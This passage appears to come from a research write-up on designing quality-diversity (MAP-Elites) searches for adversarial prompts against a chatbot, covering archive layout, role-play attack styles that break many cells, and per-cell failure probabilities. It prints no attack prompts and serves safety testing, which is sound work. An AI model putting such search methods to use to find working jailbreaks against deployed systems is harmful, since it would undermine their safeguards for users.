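The nearest precedent is *DeepHyperion*, a tool that Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021) built to test image classifiers and self-driving cars. They measured three features of handwritten digits, including the boldness of the strokes, and ran a separate MAP-Elites search for each of the three pairs of features. In one-hour runs, each search found misread digits in more than 100 cells of its map. They used pairs to make the maps easier to read and discuss, not to achieve pairwise coverage.

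For the chatbot, separate searches would be wasteful, because every prompt contains ten pairs and could be a candidate in all ten archives at once. With 2,400 prompts, each cell would receive an average of 57 candidates. Scores like those in RainbowPlus would suit this better than direct comparisons, which would require the judge to compare each response with those in ten cells.

The drawback is that one strong attack style could break most of the archives. Of the 424 cells, 224 don't fix the attack style. If role play worked every time, the search could use it to break all 224, including the cell for Arabic and JSON, even if neither value made the attack more effective. A broken cell would show that an attack exists with those two values, but not that the values contributed to it.

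Zohdinasab and colleagues also calculate a failure probability for each cell, which is the share of inputs generated there that fail. They call a combination highly likely to fail only if this share exceeds 80% and the lower end of its confidence interval exceeds 65%. The same calculation would help someone testing a chatbot distinguish cells that failed once from cells that fail repeatedly. It would still overstate the ordinary failure rate, because the search creates new inputs from ones that already fail or come close to failing.

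Using array rows as cells is better for a tester who wants to know which attributes matter, because every prompt has a prescribed value for all five attributes. Ten small archives suit a tester who mainly wants to know whether any attack exists for each pair.
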